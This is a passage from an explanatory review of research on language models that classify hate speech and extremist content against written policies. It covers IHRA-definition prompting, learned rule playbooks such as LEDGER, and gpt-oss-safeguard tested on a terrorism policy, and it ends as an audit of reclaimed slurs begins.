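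Patel and colleagues take no position on whether the definition is right. Their scores measure the models' agreement with annotators who applied that definition, so a reader who rejects it would count some of the models' errors differently.

### When the longer text helped

The researchers compared five prompts.

| Prompt | What the model received |
|---|---|
| No definition | A request to classify the tweet as antisemitic or not |
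| Short definition | The core IHRA definition |
| Full text | The definition, explanation and examples (767 tokens) |
| Step by step | The full text and "Let's think step by step" |
| Guided steps | The full text and five things to work through |

Adding the short definition hardly helped. F1 stayed level or fell slightly for most models, and only QwQ 32B clearly gained (0.03). This isn't very surprising, as the phrase "a certain perception of Jews" gives a model little help with a borderline tweet.

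Replacing the short definition with the full text raised F1 for most models but lowered it for Llama 8B and Mistral 24B. The same two models got worse when the comparison was repeated with an average of five sampled runs and with a majority vote over thirty, so the drop wasn't a fluke of one run.

With the full text and an instruction to reason step by step, Llama 8B, Mistral 24B and Llama 70B did no better than with the short definition alone. The full text beat the short definition for every model in this comparison only when the prompt also included the guided steps. The comparison left out two Gemma models because they flagged far too much. Patel and colleagues never tested the guided steps with the short definition, so the improvement may come more from the steps than from the extra text.

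The researchers also prompted each model to define antisemitism. Five of the eight definitions referred to IHRA. Those from Llama 8B, Mistral 24B and a DeepSeek model did not, and Llama 8B and Mistral 24B were also the models that did worse with the full text. The researchers suggest that the IHRA definition may have appeared less often in these three models' training data, but three models are too few to confirm this. If this explanation is right, the full text helps partly because the model already learned the standard in training, and a platform's newly written policy would not have that advantage.

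### Steps that ask about the speaker

The guided prompt told the model to do five things:

1. Break the post down to understand how the author writes.
2. Look for sarcasm, criticism, coded language, ambiguous phrasing, quotation and news reporting.
3. Decide whether the author is promoting antisemitism or raising awareness of it.
4. Check the post against the IHRA definition and examples.
5. Use the earlier steps to judge whether the author's stance towards the Jewish community is favourable.

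With majority voting over thirty runs, these guided steps raised F1 by 0.03 to 0.13 over plain step-by-step reasoning. Llama 8B gained the most, and Llama 70B had the highest score, 0.66, up from 0.57. The steps also nearly eliminated refusals. Llama 8B had sometimes treated the task as a request to write antisemitic posts and refused it, but with the guided steps its refusal rate fell to 0.07%.

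Llama 70B with guided steps scored 0.73 on an earlier version of the dataset, which had 6,941 tweets. Another team had reported 0.70 for a GPT-3.5 model fine-tuned on about 22,000 labelled examples. A good prompt can therefore compete with a trained classifier, at least one built on a model that is now old.

The extra accuracy requires more computation. Guided answers were about twice as long as step-by-step ones on average. Mistral 24B used 48 tokens per tweet with the full text alone and 489 with the guided steps.

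The researchers removed the steps one at a time to see which ones mattered. Scores fell without steps 2, 3 or 5. Removing step 1 mainly affected Mistral 8B, whose F1 dropped from 0.49 to 0.44. Removing step 4, the instruction to check the definition, seems to have slightly improved most models' scores, although the definition itself stayed in the prompt.

The useful steps concern who is speaking and why, which the IHRA text barely covers. Reminding the model to follow the definition added nothing. Step 5 improved agreement with the labels, but it is questionable because it has the model consider whether the stance is favourable, which isn't IHRA's criterion. Someone could admire Jews and still repeat the myth that they control the banks.

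### Mistakes that guidance did not remove

All eight models gave the same wrong label to 260 tweets. Two of the researchers sorted these errors by hand and attributed 28% to offensive or stereotyped language, 25% to quotation and news reporting, and 21% to the expression of opinions. Most false positives involved offensive or stereotyped language, while most false negatives involved quotation and news reporting. One false positive came from a baseball fan who mentioned the player Kiké Hernández, whose first name resembles a slur.

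The models' written reasoning shows that guidance can fail when a model completes a step but doesn't use the result. In one tweet, the user had mistyped "likes" as the same slur. Llama 70B worked through the guided steps and noted that the tweet neither targeted Jews nor seemed to promote antisemitism. It still flagged the tweet, claiming that IHRA lists the word as an example, though IHRA's text doesn't list any slurs. In another case, the model recognised sarcasm in a tweet mocking the idea that George Soros controls all Jews, but flagged that too.

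Better wording could not have prevented all the errors, because the annotators could open links, images and replies, while the models had only the text. Patel and colleagues agree that some of the tweets the models missed can't be judged without that context.

### LEDGER: learning rules from mistakes

Patel and colleagues wrote their guidance by hand. Badhe and Tiwari (2026), in *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough*, generate theirs automatically with LEDGER, a method that leaves the official policy unchanged and learns a "playbook" of about ten short rules to go with it.

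LEDGER uses two models. A small, fast one (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in the main tests) classifies posts. A stronger one, either Gemini 4 Argon or Claude Opus 5.5, writes the rules and has no role after that. The procedure runs as follows:

1. The classifier labels 240 to 480 training posts using only the official policy, and LEDGER separates its right answers from its wrong ones.
2. LEDGER checks whether the classifier flags too much or too little. If it flags too much, more of the playbook goes to exceptions. If it flags too little, more goes to violations.
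3. The stronger model drafts the rules. Each one states when it applies, what the verdict should be, and when it does not apply.
4. The classifier labels the posts again with the policy and the playbook, and cites the rules it used. In each section of the policy, it has to check exceptions before violations. If no rule fits, it falls back on the official text.
5. For each rule, LEDGER counts the errors it fixed and the correct answers it broke. It also counts new false positives on posts that mention protected groups.
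6. LEDGER locks reliable rules and deletes those that go unused or do more harm than good. It sends the rest back to the stronger model, along with the posts they got wrong, for another round.

A rule is locked only if accuracy is at least 80% on the posts that cite it and at least 80% of the verdicts it changes between right and wrong go from wrong to right. Choosing the final playbook takes another 100 to 200 labelled posts, for a total of 340 to 680, still far fewer than a conventional classifier needs.

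One learned exception labels reclaimed language and counterspeech that condemns bigotry as "normal" unless the post expresses hostility towards a group. It would probably apply to the earlier post in which the writer reports a remark about Muslims by a man on the bus and calls it disgraceful. The classifier would still have to recognise that the hostility is the man's and not the writer's.

### Errors fixed and correct answers broken

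A new rule can correct some verdicts and spoil others. If *F* is the number of errors the rules fix, *B* the number of correct answers they break, and *N* the number of posts, then:

change in accuracy = (*F* − *B*) ÷ *N*

Suppose a classifier gets 140 of 200 posts right, or 70%. One set of rules fixes 24 of the 60 errors but breaks 10 correct answers, so accuracy rises to 77%. A second set fixes 30 errors but breaks 36 correct answers, so accuracy falls to 67%. A policy author who looked only at the original 60 errors would prefer the second set because it fixes more of them.

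This happened on HateXplain, a dataset of posts from Twitter and Gab. Badhe and Tiwari had the stronger model write a flat list of ten rules based only on the classifier's errors. On 500 test posts, the list fixed 89 errors but broke 96 correct answers, so accuracy fell from 60.2% to 58.8%. LEDGER's ten rules fixed 79 errors and broke 37 correct answers, which raised accuracy to 68.6%.

The balance also depends on how accurate the classifier already was. LEDGER fixed 39.7% of the errors and broke 12.3% of the correct answers. If a classifier was already right on 95% of posts, the same rates would lower its accuracy by 9.7 points, because correct answers would far outnumber errors. The rules would probably break fewer answers on ordinary posts, most of which have nothing to do with protected groups. Even so, a platform should test a playbook on both everyday content and difficult cases.

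### Gains on hate speech and on contracts

Badhe and Tiwari report that macro-F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for each category, rose by 4.2 to 11.1 points, and that false positives on posts or clauses in the subgroups they tracked fell by up to 24.1 points. These figures cover two hate speech datasets and one dataset of consumer contracts, and the results differ by dataset.

| Dataset | Macro-F1, policy only | Macro-F1, with playbook | Fixed / broken | Subgroup false positive rate |
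|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain (500 posts) | 58.9% | 68.4% | 79 / 37 | 40.9% → 16.8% |
| Social Bias Frames (350 posts) | 69.5% | 73.7% | 49 / 25 | 7.4% → 18.5% |
| Unfair-ToS (350 contract clauses) | 74.9% | 86.0% | 46 / 9 | 19.1% → 9.8% |

The 11.1-point gain comes from the contracts, and the gains for hate speech are 9.5 and 4.2 points. In the two hate speech rows, the last column is the share of non-hateful posts mentioning a protected group that the classifier labelled as hate speech. That share fell on HateXplain, from 56 to 23 of 137 posts, but rose on Social Bias Frames, a dataset that includes many implied stereotypes.

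The rise, from 2 to 5 of only 27 posts, is weak evidence of harm. But every learned playbook that Badhe and Tiwari tried on this dataset had a higher rate than the official policy alone. This is probably because the classifier had mostly been missing implied bias, and the new rules led it to flag more.

The improvement on HateXplain was uneven too. Wrong hate speech labels fell from 14 to 8 among the 23 posts mentioning African people and from 4 to 0 among the 29 mentioning women, but only from 9 to 7 among the 11 mentioning Jews.

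It is less clear which part of LEDGER's design produces the gains. The flat list lacked three of LEDGER's features: the exceptions-first order, the statements of when a rule does not apply, and the check against correct answers. In another comparison, the stronger model rewrote the whole playbook over three rounds and could see examples of both right and wrong answers. With the rewritten playbook, the classifier got 342 of the 500 HateXplain posts right, one fewer than with LEDGER. The check against correct answers may therefore matter more for accuracy than the order of the rules. LEDGER produced fewer subgroup false positives than the rewritten playbook, 23 against 38, and it records which rule the classifier cited for each verdict.

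The playbooks also helped models that were not used to learn them, raising the macro-F1 of Gemma 4 and GLM-5.2 on HateXplain by 5.7 to 15.0 points. This suggests that the rules contain information about the labels and don't work only because of one model's quirks.

### Past decisions instead of more text

A platform can also show the model how it decided similar cases. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) compared this with giving the model the full policy. The paper tested Jev and Laya, which read ordinary text like a language model but return a choice or score instead of writing an answer. One test used HateModerate, the set of examples for Facebook's 41 hate speech policies. The table shows Jev's results on 3,302 sentences.

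| Information supplied | Recall | Violation or not, correct | Exact outcome correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full written policy | 98.2% | 71.2% | 29.4% |
| Full policy and five similar past decisions | 96.5% | 76.6% | 51.6% |
| Past decisions with policy names | 90.3% | 78.2% | 50.9% |
| Past decisions with arbitrary codes for the policies | 92.6% | 83.3% | 52.5% |

An outcome is exact if Jev chooses the right policy or correctly answers that the sentence breaks none. Given only the full policy, Jev caught almost every violation, but largely because it flagged so many sentences. Flagging every sentence would have been right 59.3% of the time. Adding five past decisions raised the exact score by 22 points, and past decisions without any policy text did about as well.

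The written policy is still useful. On sentences that did break a rule, Jev identified the right rule 54.3% of the time with both the policy and past decisions, compared with 41% to 44% with past decisions alone. The task was also easier without the policy, because Jev could choose only among the policies that appeared in the five past decisions.

The benchmark also tested Jev with both complete and shortened prompts, and neither length did better on both datasets. On HateModerate, with the policy and past decisions included, Jev got 51.6% of outcomes exactly right with the shortened prompt and 45.3% with the complete one. On a test of Reddit community rules, it scored 53.6% with the shortened prompt and 56.4% with the complete one.

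Laya was much weaker. With the full policy, it flagged every violation but got only 6.2% of outcomes exactly right, and past decisions raised this to 15.5%. Neither model is a general language model, so the results may not apply to models like gpt-oss-safeguard.

### How published advice compares

Two sets of practical advice predate most of these experiments. One is a guide that OpenAI wrote with ROOST, an organisation that develops open-source safety tools. The other is *Using LLMs for Policy-Driven Content Classification* by Willner and Chakrabarti (2024), who had led safety teams at OpenAI and Facebook and later worked on CoPE. Both draw on experience and informal testing, and neither gives scores for its recommendations on wording.

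The evidence doesn't support a strict limit on policy length. OpenAI and ROOST recommend 400 to 600 tokens, yet the 767-token IHRA text helped most models. LEDGER's playbooks add 550 to 700 tokens to a policy and also helped, while a flat list with the same number of rules lowered accuracy. At these lengths, the content of the added text seems to matter more than the amount. OpenAI's warning that a long policy can confuse the model may be more relevant to policies of several thousand tokens, and none of these were that long. OpenAI and ROOST also found that each extra policy in the prompt lowers accuracy somewhat, and they suggest compressing each one to 300 to 600 tokens.

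Willner and Chakrabarti compare the order of a policy to a series of sieves. Content tends to stop at the first category that fits, so they usually put permitted content first, narrow categories before broad ones, and exclusions before inclusions. LEDGER's exceptions-first order follows the same logic, although Badhe and Tiwari didn't test the effect of the order separately.

Willner and Chakrabarti add that moving a category up the document biases the model towards it, and they recommend this for categories that are especially important to get right. A platform that moves its permitted category to the top may therefore enforce the same wording more leniently. In their shuffling test, Li and colleagues also found that order alone could change DynaGuard's verdicts.

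Both guides recommend defining key terms. Willner and Chakrabarti found that if a policy doesn't list the protected groups, a model may leave out gender or include hobbyists. But a definition has to be specific to be useful, and the short IHRA definition is too vague to achieve much.

OpenAI and ROOST recommend avoiding hedges and sending ambiguous cases to a person. IHRA's text is full of hedges. For example, its examples "could, taking into account the overall context", count as antisemitism. Gemma 12B gave no usable answer for 15% of tweets, mostly because it replied that the case was ambiguous or needed more context. Patel and colleagues had to exclude those answers, but a platform could send the tweets to human reviewers.

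In a small study for a bachelor's thesis at Delft, *The Alignment of Large Language Models' Responses to Subjective Variations*, Bunovska (2026) gave two models with 3 billion parameters six definitions of hate speech and relabelled the test sentences for each definition. Definitions from laws and platform policies generally guided the models better than ones built from an academic framework. Broad definitions worked about as well as concrete ones. Most of the six differ in substance as well as wording, so the study can't isolate the effect of phrasing.

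Willner and Chakrabarti acknowledge that policies written their way take a lot of work to maintain and are so repetitive that people find them hard to read. A platform may therefore end up with one version for its users and another for its model, and the two can become inconsistent over time.

### Whether learned rules clarify a policy or change it

LEDGER is meant to keep the official policy fixed while the playbook explains it, but the learned rules for HateXplain only partly fit this description. Badhe and Tiwari based the official policy on the dataset's own categories. The policy defines hate speech as anything that attacks, demeans or degrades people because of a protected characteristic, and it lists race, sexual orientation, disability and refugee status among these characteristics.

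The exception for posts that condemn bigotry only clarifies the definition, since condemning an attack on a group isn't an attack on it. Two other exceptions change what counts as hate speech. One downgrades "cultural or socioeconomic stereotyping" and partisan hostility about migrant groups from hate speech to offensive, unless the post incites violence, treats the group as subhuman or criminal by nature, or uses severe racial slurs. For example, the invented post "Refugees are scroungers, every one of them" is hate speech under the official text because it demeans people for being refugees, but it is only offensive under the learned rule.

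The other exception downgrades homophobic, ableist and gendered epithets used as casual insults, unless they appear alongside racial or ethnic slurs. The official policy does not rank protected groups this way.

These two rules fixed 22 of the 23 subgroup false positives that the playbook corrected on the training posts. Most of the apparent gain in fairness therefore came from rules that arguably narrow the definition of hate speech. The rule on stereotyping was wrong in 33 of the 63 training cases where the classifier cited it. LEDGER kept it because it fixed 16 errors and turned only 8 correct answers into errors.

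Such rules can reasonably be defended. "Demeans" is vague, so the annotators had to draw the line somewhere, and the playbook records where they drew it. Large platforms' exacting rules for their reviewers do much the same. A list of ten rules with a record of each one's mistakes is also much easier to inspect than the weights of a fine-tuned model. Badhe and Tiwari recommend that experts and affected groups review a playbook before anyone uses it.

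However, the labels determine the content of LEDGER's rules. If annotators tend to let homophobic insults pass, LEDGER will turn that habit into a rule, even though the public text will still include a commitment to equal protection. On HateXplain, the classifier cited a playbook rule for 99.6% of test posts, so it almost never relied on the official policy alone. The results also depend on which model writes the rules. With the same policy and labels, Gemini 4 Argon's playbook reduced the false positives on posts mentioning African people from 14 to 8, while Claude Opus 5.5's left them at 14.

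A platform could check a learned rule by showing the posts whose verdicts the rule changed to reviewers who have only the official policy. If the reviewers disagree with one another, the rule is settling an ambiguity in the policy. If they mostly agree on the old verdict, the rule has amended the policy, and the platform should either drop the rule or change the public policy text to match. Badhe and Tiwari don't report such a check.

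## Studies of extremist content under competing definitions

Hate speech policies usually list the groups they protect, which gives readers a common starting point. Extremism policies often lack one because general definitions of extremism conflict. A few studies have put different definitions into a model's prompt to see how much the choice matters.

### An early test with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Most earlier work on detecting extremism used trained classifiers. More than half the papers covered by *A survey on extremism analysis using natural language processing* used classification algorithms, especially in the first years of ISIS activity. Dong, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Large Language Models for Online Extremism Research*, tried written definitions instead. They collected tweets in May 2023 using keywords associated with the far right and the far left, and labelled 542 of them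 by hand. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 then judged 100 tweets from each keyword set under four prompts:

- **Naive:** a request to say whether the post is extremist, with no definition.
- **Lay definition:** a sentence describing extremist posts as ones that spread extreme views and can fuel hate or conflict.
- **Expert role:** the lay definition, plus an instruction to act as a politically neutral expert.
- **Professional definition:** the expert role with a detailed list that covers threats, glorification of violence, hostility towards groups, fabricated misinformation and support for known extremist groups.

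More detail in the prompt generally helped, but not always. For GPT-3.5, the professional definition gave the highest F1 of the four prompts on the far-right set (0.89) and the lowest on the far-left set (0.83).

The two models also made different kinds of mistakes. The table shows their errors with the lay definition.

| Model | Keyword set | Non-extremist posts wrongly flagged | Extremist posts missed |
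|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Far right | 21 of 41 | 2 of 59 |
| GPT-3.5 | Far left | 13 of 34 | 2 of 66 |
| GPT-4 | Far right | 11 of 41 | 0 of 59 |
| GPT-4 | Far left | 0 of 34 | 21 of 66 |

Under the same definition, GPT-4 was too strict on one set of tweets and too lenient on the other. An author's politics can't be inferred from the keywords, so this apparent political bias may not be real. Dong and colleagues point out that an extremist tweet with a far-left keyword may come from someone on the right who is attacking the left.

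The study also includes very little violent extremist content. In a further test, the researchers sorted 140 of the extremist posts by type. Of these, 133 expressed hostility towards a group, six contained direct threats, and none supported a known extremist organisation. The results therefore apply more to hate speech than to terrorist content.

### Three definitions and 200,000 documents

Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026), in *Beyond the pale*, ran a much larger comparison at the University of Manchester. To find out how much extremist text is in language model training data, they took a random sample of 200,000 documents from Dolma, an open collection of English text mostly from the web. The task had the same form as moderation, though the purpose was different. A general model received a definition and a document, and answered "Yes" or "No". The prompt told it to use only the content and ignore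 the source and author.

They compared three definitions:

- **The UK government's definition** covers the promotion of an ideology based on violence, hatred or intolerance. The ideology must aim to destroy other people's fundamental rights, to overturn liberal democracy, or to create a "permissive environment" for others to do either.
- **J.M. Berger's definition** concerns groups. Extremism is the belief that the success or survival of one's own group can never be separated from hostile action against another. Hostile action ranges from verbal attacks to genocide.
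- **Alex Schmid's definition** describes political expression that the moderate mainstream finds unacceptable. It lists typical traits of extremists, such as being intolerant, authoritarian and willing to use violence against opponents.

A hypothetical pamphlet that calls on the army to abolish elections and crush all dissent would probably meet the UK and Schmid definitions, but it would meet Berger's only if it also set one group against another.

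### Whether the models applied the definitions consistently

Nikolaev and Mattheis had no labels for the 200,000 documents, so they couldn't calculate precision or recall. Instead, they checked for consistency using a fourth prompt that contained all three definitions and told the model to answer "Yes" if the document met any of them. A consistent model should flag more documents with this prompt than with any single definition, including nearly all the documents flagged with the single definitions.

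The table shows how many documents each model flagged. The last column gives the number it flagged under at least one of the separate definitions. This number is a range calculated from the published overlaps, because the paper doesn't report how many documents each model flagged under all three.

| Model | Berger | Schmid | UK | Combined prompt | At least one separate definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
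| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 1,356 | 1,058 | 587 | 1,262 | 1,727–1,789 |
| Qwen 2.5 (72B) | 373 | 680 | 519 | 986 | 742–799 |
| Qwen 3.5 (27B) | 367 | 329 | 315 | 526 | 444–480 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 301 | 205 | 195 | 390 | 351–392 |

Llama 3.3 failed the check because it flagged fewer documents with the combined prompt than with Berger's definition alone. It did not flag 450 of the 1,356 documents it had flagged under Berger's definition, even though the combined prompt included that definition.

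The other three models passed, but the check is fairly loose. A model that applied the combined prompt exactly would flag the same documents it had flagged under the separate definitions. Qwen 2.5 flagged at least 187 documents too many. Gemma 4's total looks right, but it no longer flagged 69 of the 301 documents it had flagged under Berger's definition, and it flagged at least 67 that it had not flagged under any separate definition. Putting several definitions in one prompt can therefore change verdicts even when the standard stays the same.

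Nikolaev and Mattheis conclude that Qwen 3.5 offers the best balance of consistency and precision. They write that, when given the combined prompt, it stopped flagging an average of 3% of the documents it had flagged under a single definition, compared with 11% for Gemma 4. But their published counts give 3% for Qwen 2.5 and about 10% for Qwen 3.5, so Qwen 3.5 is barely more consistent than Gemma 4.

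The choice of model affected the number of flags more than the choice of definition did. Under Schmid's definition, Llama 3.3 flagged five times as many documents as Gemma 4. Within a single model, the broadest definition produced at most 2.3 times as many flags as the narrowest. Berger's definition produced the most flags for three of the models but the fewest for Qwen 2.5, so a platform can't tell from the wording alone which definition will lead to more removals.

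As a second filter, GPT-4o mini rechecked every flagged document using all three definitions combined. It confirmed 77% of Gemma 4's flags under the UK definition but only 21% of Llama 3.3's under Berger's. Two models can agree and both be wrong. The combined definitions also meant that GPT-4o mini could confirm a flag made under the UK definition when the document met only Berger's.

### An expert reads thirty texts

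Mattheis, who specialises in extremist speech, then read 30 texts three times on different days and sorted them into categories. Both Gemma 4 and GPT-4o mini had marked these texts as extremist, ten for each definition. The texts ran from a paragraph to about four pages.

| Expert's category | UK | Schmid | Berger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremist narratives | 5 | 3 | 2 | 10 |
| Hate speech without extremist narratives | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
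| News about extremism or terrorism | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Violent or highly partisan, but not extremist | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Unclear without local context | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Makes extreme ideas seem normal | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Unproblematic | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Mattheis judged only ten of the texts, a third of the total, to be extremist, although two models had agreed on all of them. Nine of the ten were right-wing and one was left-wing.

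Mattheis applied a separate standard, so these figures aren't quite precision scores for the three definitions. Under that standard, a text counted as extremist if it contained known extremist narratives, promoted extremist figures or repeated extremist conspiracy theories. Berger's definition treats verbal attacks as hostile action, so a model that followed it closely could be right to flag some of the four hate speech texts. Flagging the news articles is more clearly a mistake, because reporting an attack neither promotes an ideology, which the UK definition requires, nor shows that the reporter believes in hostile action.

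The differences between the definitions could easily be due to chance. If texts flagged under the UK and Berger definitions were equally likely to be extremist, samples of ten would still differ by at least three about a quarter of the time. The two groups also overlap heavily, with 128 of the 150 texts that both models marked as extremist under the UK definition also among the 176 they marked under Berger's. If half of the UK texts were extremist, as in the sample, at least 30% of the Berger texts would be too. The true gap would then be at most about 20 percentage points, compared with 30 in the samples (5 and 2 out of ten).

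Mattheis was also the only reader, so the study can't show how often experts would disagree. Another expert might have classified some of the four unclear texts, which were political discussions from outside Europe and North America. Three of them were found with Schmid's wording, and Nikolaev and Mattheis note that if those three proved to be extremist, Schmid's definition might be the best at finding such material.

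### Missed documents and missing jihadist texts

The study has no estimate of recall because nobody checked the documents that the models rejected. Nikolaev and Mattheis estimate that about 100 of the 200,000 documents, or one in 2,000, contain extremist narratives or hate speech, which they treat as a lower bound. Even if Gemma 4 had missed as many as it found, a person would have to read about 2,000 rejected documents to find one it missed. A platform measuring its misses on ordinary posts would have the same problem.

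None of the 30 texts contained jihadist narratives, and only one, a news story, concerned jihadist terrorism. Nikolaev and Mattheis suggest that platforms may already remove much of this material because designation lists focus on jihadist groups, so less of it ends up in web collections. They also suggest that it may be rare in the sources Dolma draws on.

The models may also have failed to recognise jihadist texts, and the study can't rule this out without checking the documents they rejected. The sample is also too small to show that jihadist texts are rare among the flagged ones. If one in 20 were jihadist, a random sample of 30 would still contain none about a fifth of the time. Because Dolma is in English, the study offers no evidence about propaganda in other languages, such as Arabic or French.

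### A terrorism policy for gpt-oss-safeguard

Both studies used general models and short definitions. A test closer to real moderation comes from the Christchurch Call, a joint effort by governments and technology companies that began after the 2019 attack. Its secretariat, the Christchurch Call Foundation, wrote a template terrorism policy for gpt-oss-safeguard and reported test results in April 2026, alongside an annex called *Approaches to Defining Terrorism and Violent Extremism*.

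The policy defines terrorism and violent extremism, then lists eight kinds of content to remove, including fundraising, recruitment, attack instructions, praise, incitement and material that terrorist groups produce. Some rules are specific enough to check against the text. For example, a threat normally counts as credible only if it has at least two indicators, such as a named target and evidence of access to weapons.

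The Foundation tested the model on 170 items, of which 126 violated the policy. The model caught 114 of these and wrongly flagged none of the 44 permitted items, for a precision of 100% and a recall of 90.5%. It found all 17 credible threats and all 14 sets of attack instructions, but only 12 of the 17 recruitment posts.

These results are much better than gpt-oss-safeguard's violence scores in Zentropi's comparison, though the policies and posts were different. The perfect precision is based on only 44 permitted items, which are too few to measure a low false positive rate. A classifier that wrongly flagged 5% of permitted content would make no mistakes on 44 such items about one time in ten. The Foundation itself wrote the policy and supplied the expert judgements, and its report doesn't break the results down by language or ideology.

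The Foundation examined the 12 misses. Five involved lesser-known extremist groups that the model didn't recognise. In four, the model identified potential harm but did not classify it as terrorism or violent extremism, whereas the Foundation's experts did. Two posts presented attack tactics as advice, or presented support for a group as a community event or political activity. The last was a threat against a public figure.

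The policy also has an exception for news, education, research and art. All 14 items in this category stayed up, but the model often confused them with content unrelated to terrorism. Only 72.2% of the items it labeled as exceptions belonged in that category. The Foundation attributes these errors to the difficulty of telling the two permitted categories apart.

The wording of the policy may be partly responsible. The Foundation describes the exception as covering content that would otherwise violate the policy. But under the policy text, the exception doesn't apply if the content fits any of the eight forbidden categories. Read literally, the exception can't permit anything the policy would otherwise remove. A documentary that included a terrorist group's statement would fall under the ban on material produced by such groups, whatever the film-maker's purpose. The test found no such removals,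 but a model that followed the text more strictly could remove such a documentary.

### What the text of a post cannot settle

The five misses involving lesser-known groups are examples of a more general problem, which is that some posts can't be classified reliably without information about the group they mention. An invented example is "Tickets for Saturday's concert are £10, and all proceeds go to the Harrow Lane Brotherhood." This post is harmless if the Brotherhood is a choir, but if it is a violent extremist group, the post is fundraising for it. Rewording the definition of terrorism wouldn't help, because it wouldn't show who the Brotherhood are.

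The model's knowledge of such groups may also be out of date. The Foundation recommends giving gpt-oss-safeguard a reference list, but doesn't report a second test of how much this would help. It also warns against relying on official lists alone, because governments designed them for financial sanctions and intelligence sharing, and they leave out people who carry out attacks alone. The Foundation therefore publishes its own list of 31 attacks since 2019, but notes that not all the perpetrators faced terrorism charges or investigations.

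Sometimes a post only links to the violating material. In *Tackling terrorist content online*, Macdonald and Staniforth describe how Islamic State supporters store propaganda on many small file-sharing sites and then post the links on larger platforms. A classifier that receives only the post gets a web address and perhaps a few popular hashtags. The age of the account and an unusual volume of posts may be better evidence than the words. Macdonald and Staniforth say that automated systems can often detect such signs without human help, but that decisions about content still depend heavily on people.

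The source of a text can also matter. One of the documents that Mattheis classified as extremist or hateful came from an investigative archive of leaked chats from extremist communities. A policy with an exception for documentation might permit the archive copy and forbid the original chat, even though the words are the same. In the Manchester study, the models were prompted to ignore the source, so they could not make this distinction.

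Coded language is a smaller obstacle, because a policy author can explain it in the prompt. *IYKYK* (2025) tested eight language models on the coded vocabulary of two extremist communities and found that adding context to the prompt substantially improved the results of models trained to follow instructions. Someone still has to update the explanations as the vocabulary changes.

### Material with no organisation behind it

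Even a complete, current list of terrorist groups would miss much of the material that inspires attacks. GIFCT's *Broadening the GIFCT Hash-Sharing Database Taxonomy* (2021) cites the manifestos of the attackers in Oslo in 2011 and in Christchurch and El Paso in 2019. None of the three manifestos qualified for GIFCT's shared database at the time, because the attackers had no link to a group on the UN list and the database didn't accept PDF files, the usual format for manifestos. The El Paso attacker had cited the Christchurch manifesto as an inspiration.

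GIFCT decided to add attacker manifestos to its hash-sharing database, and Macdonald and Staniforth later listed PDFs among the file types that members can share. But a hash only identifies copies of a file that someone has already found. A platform needs a person or a classifier to recognise a new manifesto from its contents.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation, proposed a way to classify such content without starting from a group. Davey, Comerford and colleagues (2021), in *A Taxonomy for the Classification of Post-Organisational Violent Extremist & Terrorist Content*, developed it from five cases. These included more than a million messages from white supremacist Telegram channels and a two-terabyte archive kept by ISIS supporters. They sort content by its main function:

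- **Instructional** material gives practical guidance, such as how to carry out an attack or do combat drills.
- **Ideological** material sets out a violent extremist view of the world.
- **Inspirational** material reinforces an extremist mindset, for example by provoking hatred of a group or pride in a cause.

They also record whether the content is violent and whether a group produced it. A platform could use these distinctions to write a narrow policy that forbids only violent material, or a broader one that also covers non-violent ideology. The broader policy would reach ideas like the "great replacement" theory, which was nominally non-violent but helped inspire the Christchurch attack. It would also come much closer to covering ordinary political argument about immigration.

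Bomb-making instructions are fairly easy to recognise from the text, but inspirational material is much harder because people can use almost anything to support an extremist cause. The Oslo attacker's manifesto quoted British newspaper columnists, and far-right extremists may share official statistics on a country's ethnic make-up. Davey and colleagues therefore focus on content whose creator evidently meant to inspire violent extremism. This excludes the newspaper columns, but it makes the label depend on intent, which a classifier often can't determine from one item.

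Even deciding whether a group produced something can require outside knowledge. The preacher Anwar al-Awlaki became associated with al-Qaeda in the Arabian Peninsula, but much of his work predates that association. Davey and colleagues count a leader's unbranded texts as group material only if the leader belonged to the group at the time. To apply this rule, a classifier would need the date of the text and some biographical information about the leader.

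The taxonomy could help a policy author write separate rules for instructions, ideology and inspiration. However, ISD's analysts developed and applied it themselves, so the work doesn't show how accurately a language model would use the categories.

### Why there is so little test data

There is very little public evidence on how policy-as-prompt classifiers handle violent extremism. The Foundation's 170-item test appears to be the only published test of gpt-oss-safeguard under a full terrorism policy. No published test appears to measure how well a policy-as-prompt classifier applies a custom policy to jihadist material in Arabic or any other non-English language.

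Larger collections of extremist text exist, but they are uneven and often serve other purposes. *Unifying the Extremes* (2025) uses 173,359 posts from a white supremacist forum and 51,266 from incel communities on Reddit, but its Islamist material consists only of quotations from religious and political leaders, which are a poor substitute for ordinary supporters' posts. The 3,840 prompts in *XGUARD* (2025) test whether language models will produce extremist content, not whether they can recognise it under a policy.

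Disagreement over definitions is one reason for the shortage of datasets. A dataset labeled under Berger's definition can't supply correct labels for a platform that uses the UK's, so researchers often have to label similar material again. Dong and colleagues add that very few extremism datasets are public, so others can't check the labels or the reported accuracy. Datasets collected by keyword also tend to miss groups that use different terms, and those collected just after an attack may not resemble ordinary posts.

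*IYKYK* notes that working with extremist material places a psychological burden on researchers, and that others could use such datasets and models to profile people unjustly or prosecute them pre-emptively. Tech Against Terrorism Europe's *Using Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning to Identify Terrorist Content Online* reports that suitable training data is hard to compile and that algorithms lack cultural sensitivity. It warns that fully automated enforcement could fall disproportionately on marginalised groups and activists. A test for this would need terrorist propaganda and many examples of permitted speech from those groups in their own languages.

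## Audits of speech that policies mean to allow

Exception clauses in a policy allow speech that looks like a violation, such as reclaimed slurs, news reports and counterspeech. Errors on this speech can have little effect on a classifier's overall score because most test sets contain little of it. A few audits have tested classifiers on this speech separately, and the most detailed concerns reclaimed slurs.

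### Three slurs and nine systems

In 2026, Chance and Chang, of the University of California, Los Angeles, published an audit of how nine systems judge 300 English posts. The set has 100 posts for each of three slurs: the n-word, the f-word (here a slur for gay men) and the b-word (a slur for women). About half the posts come from Twitter. Nearly all the others come from Dynahate, a dataset of texts that people wrote to fool a hate speech classifier.

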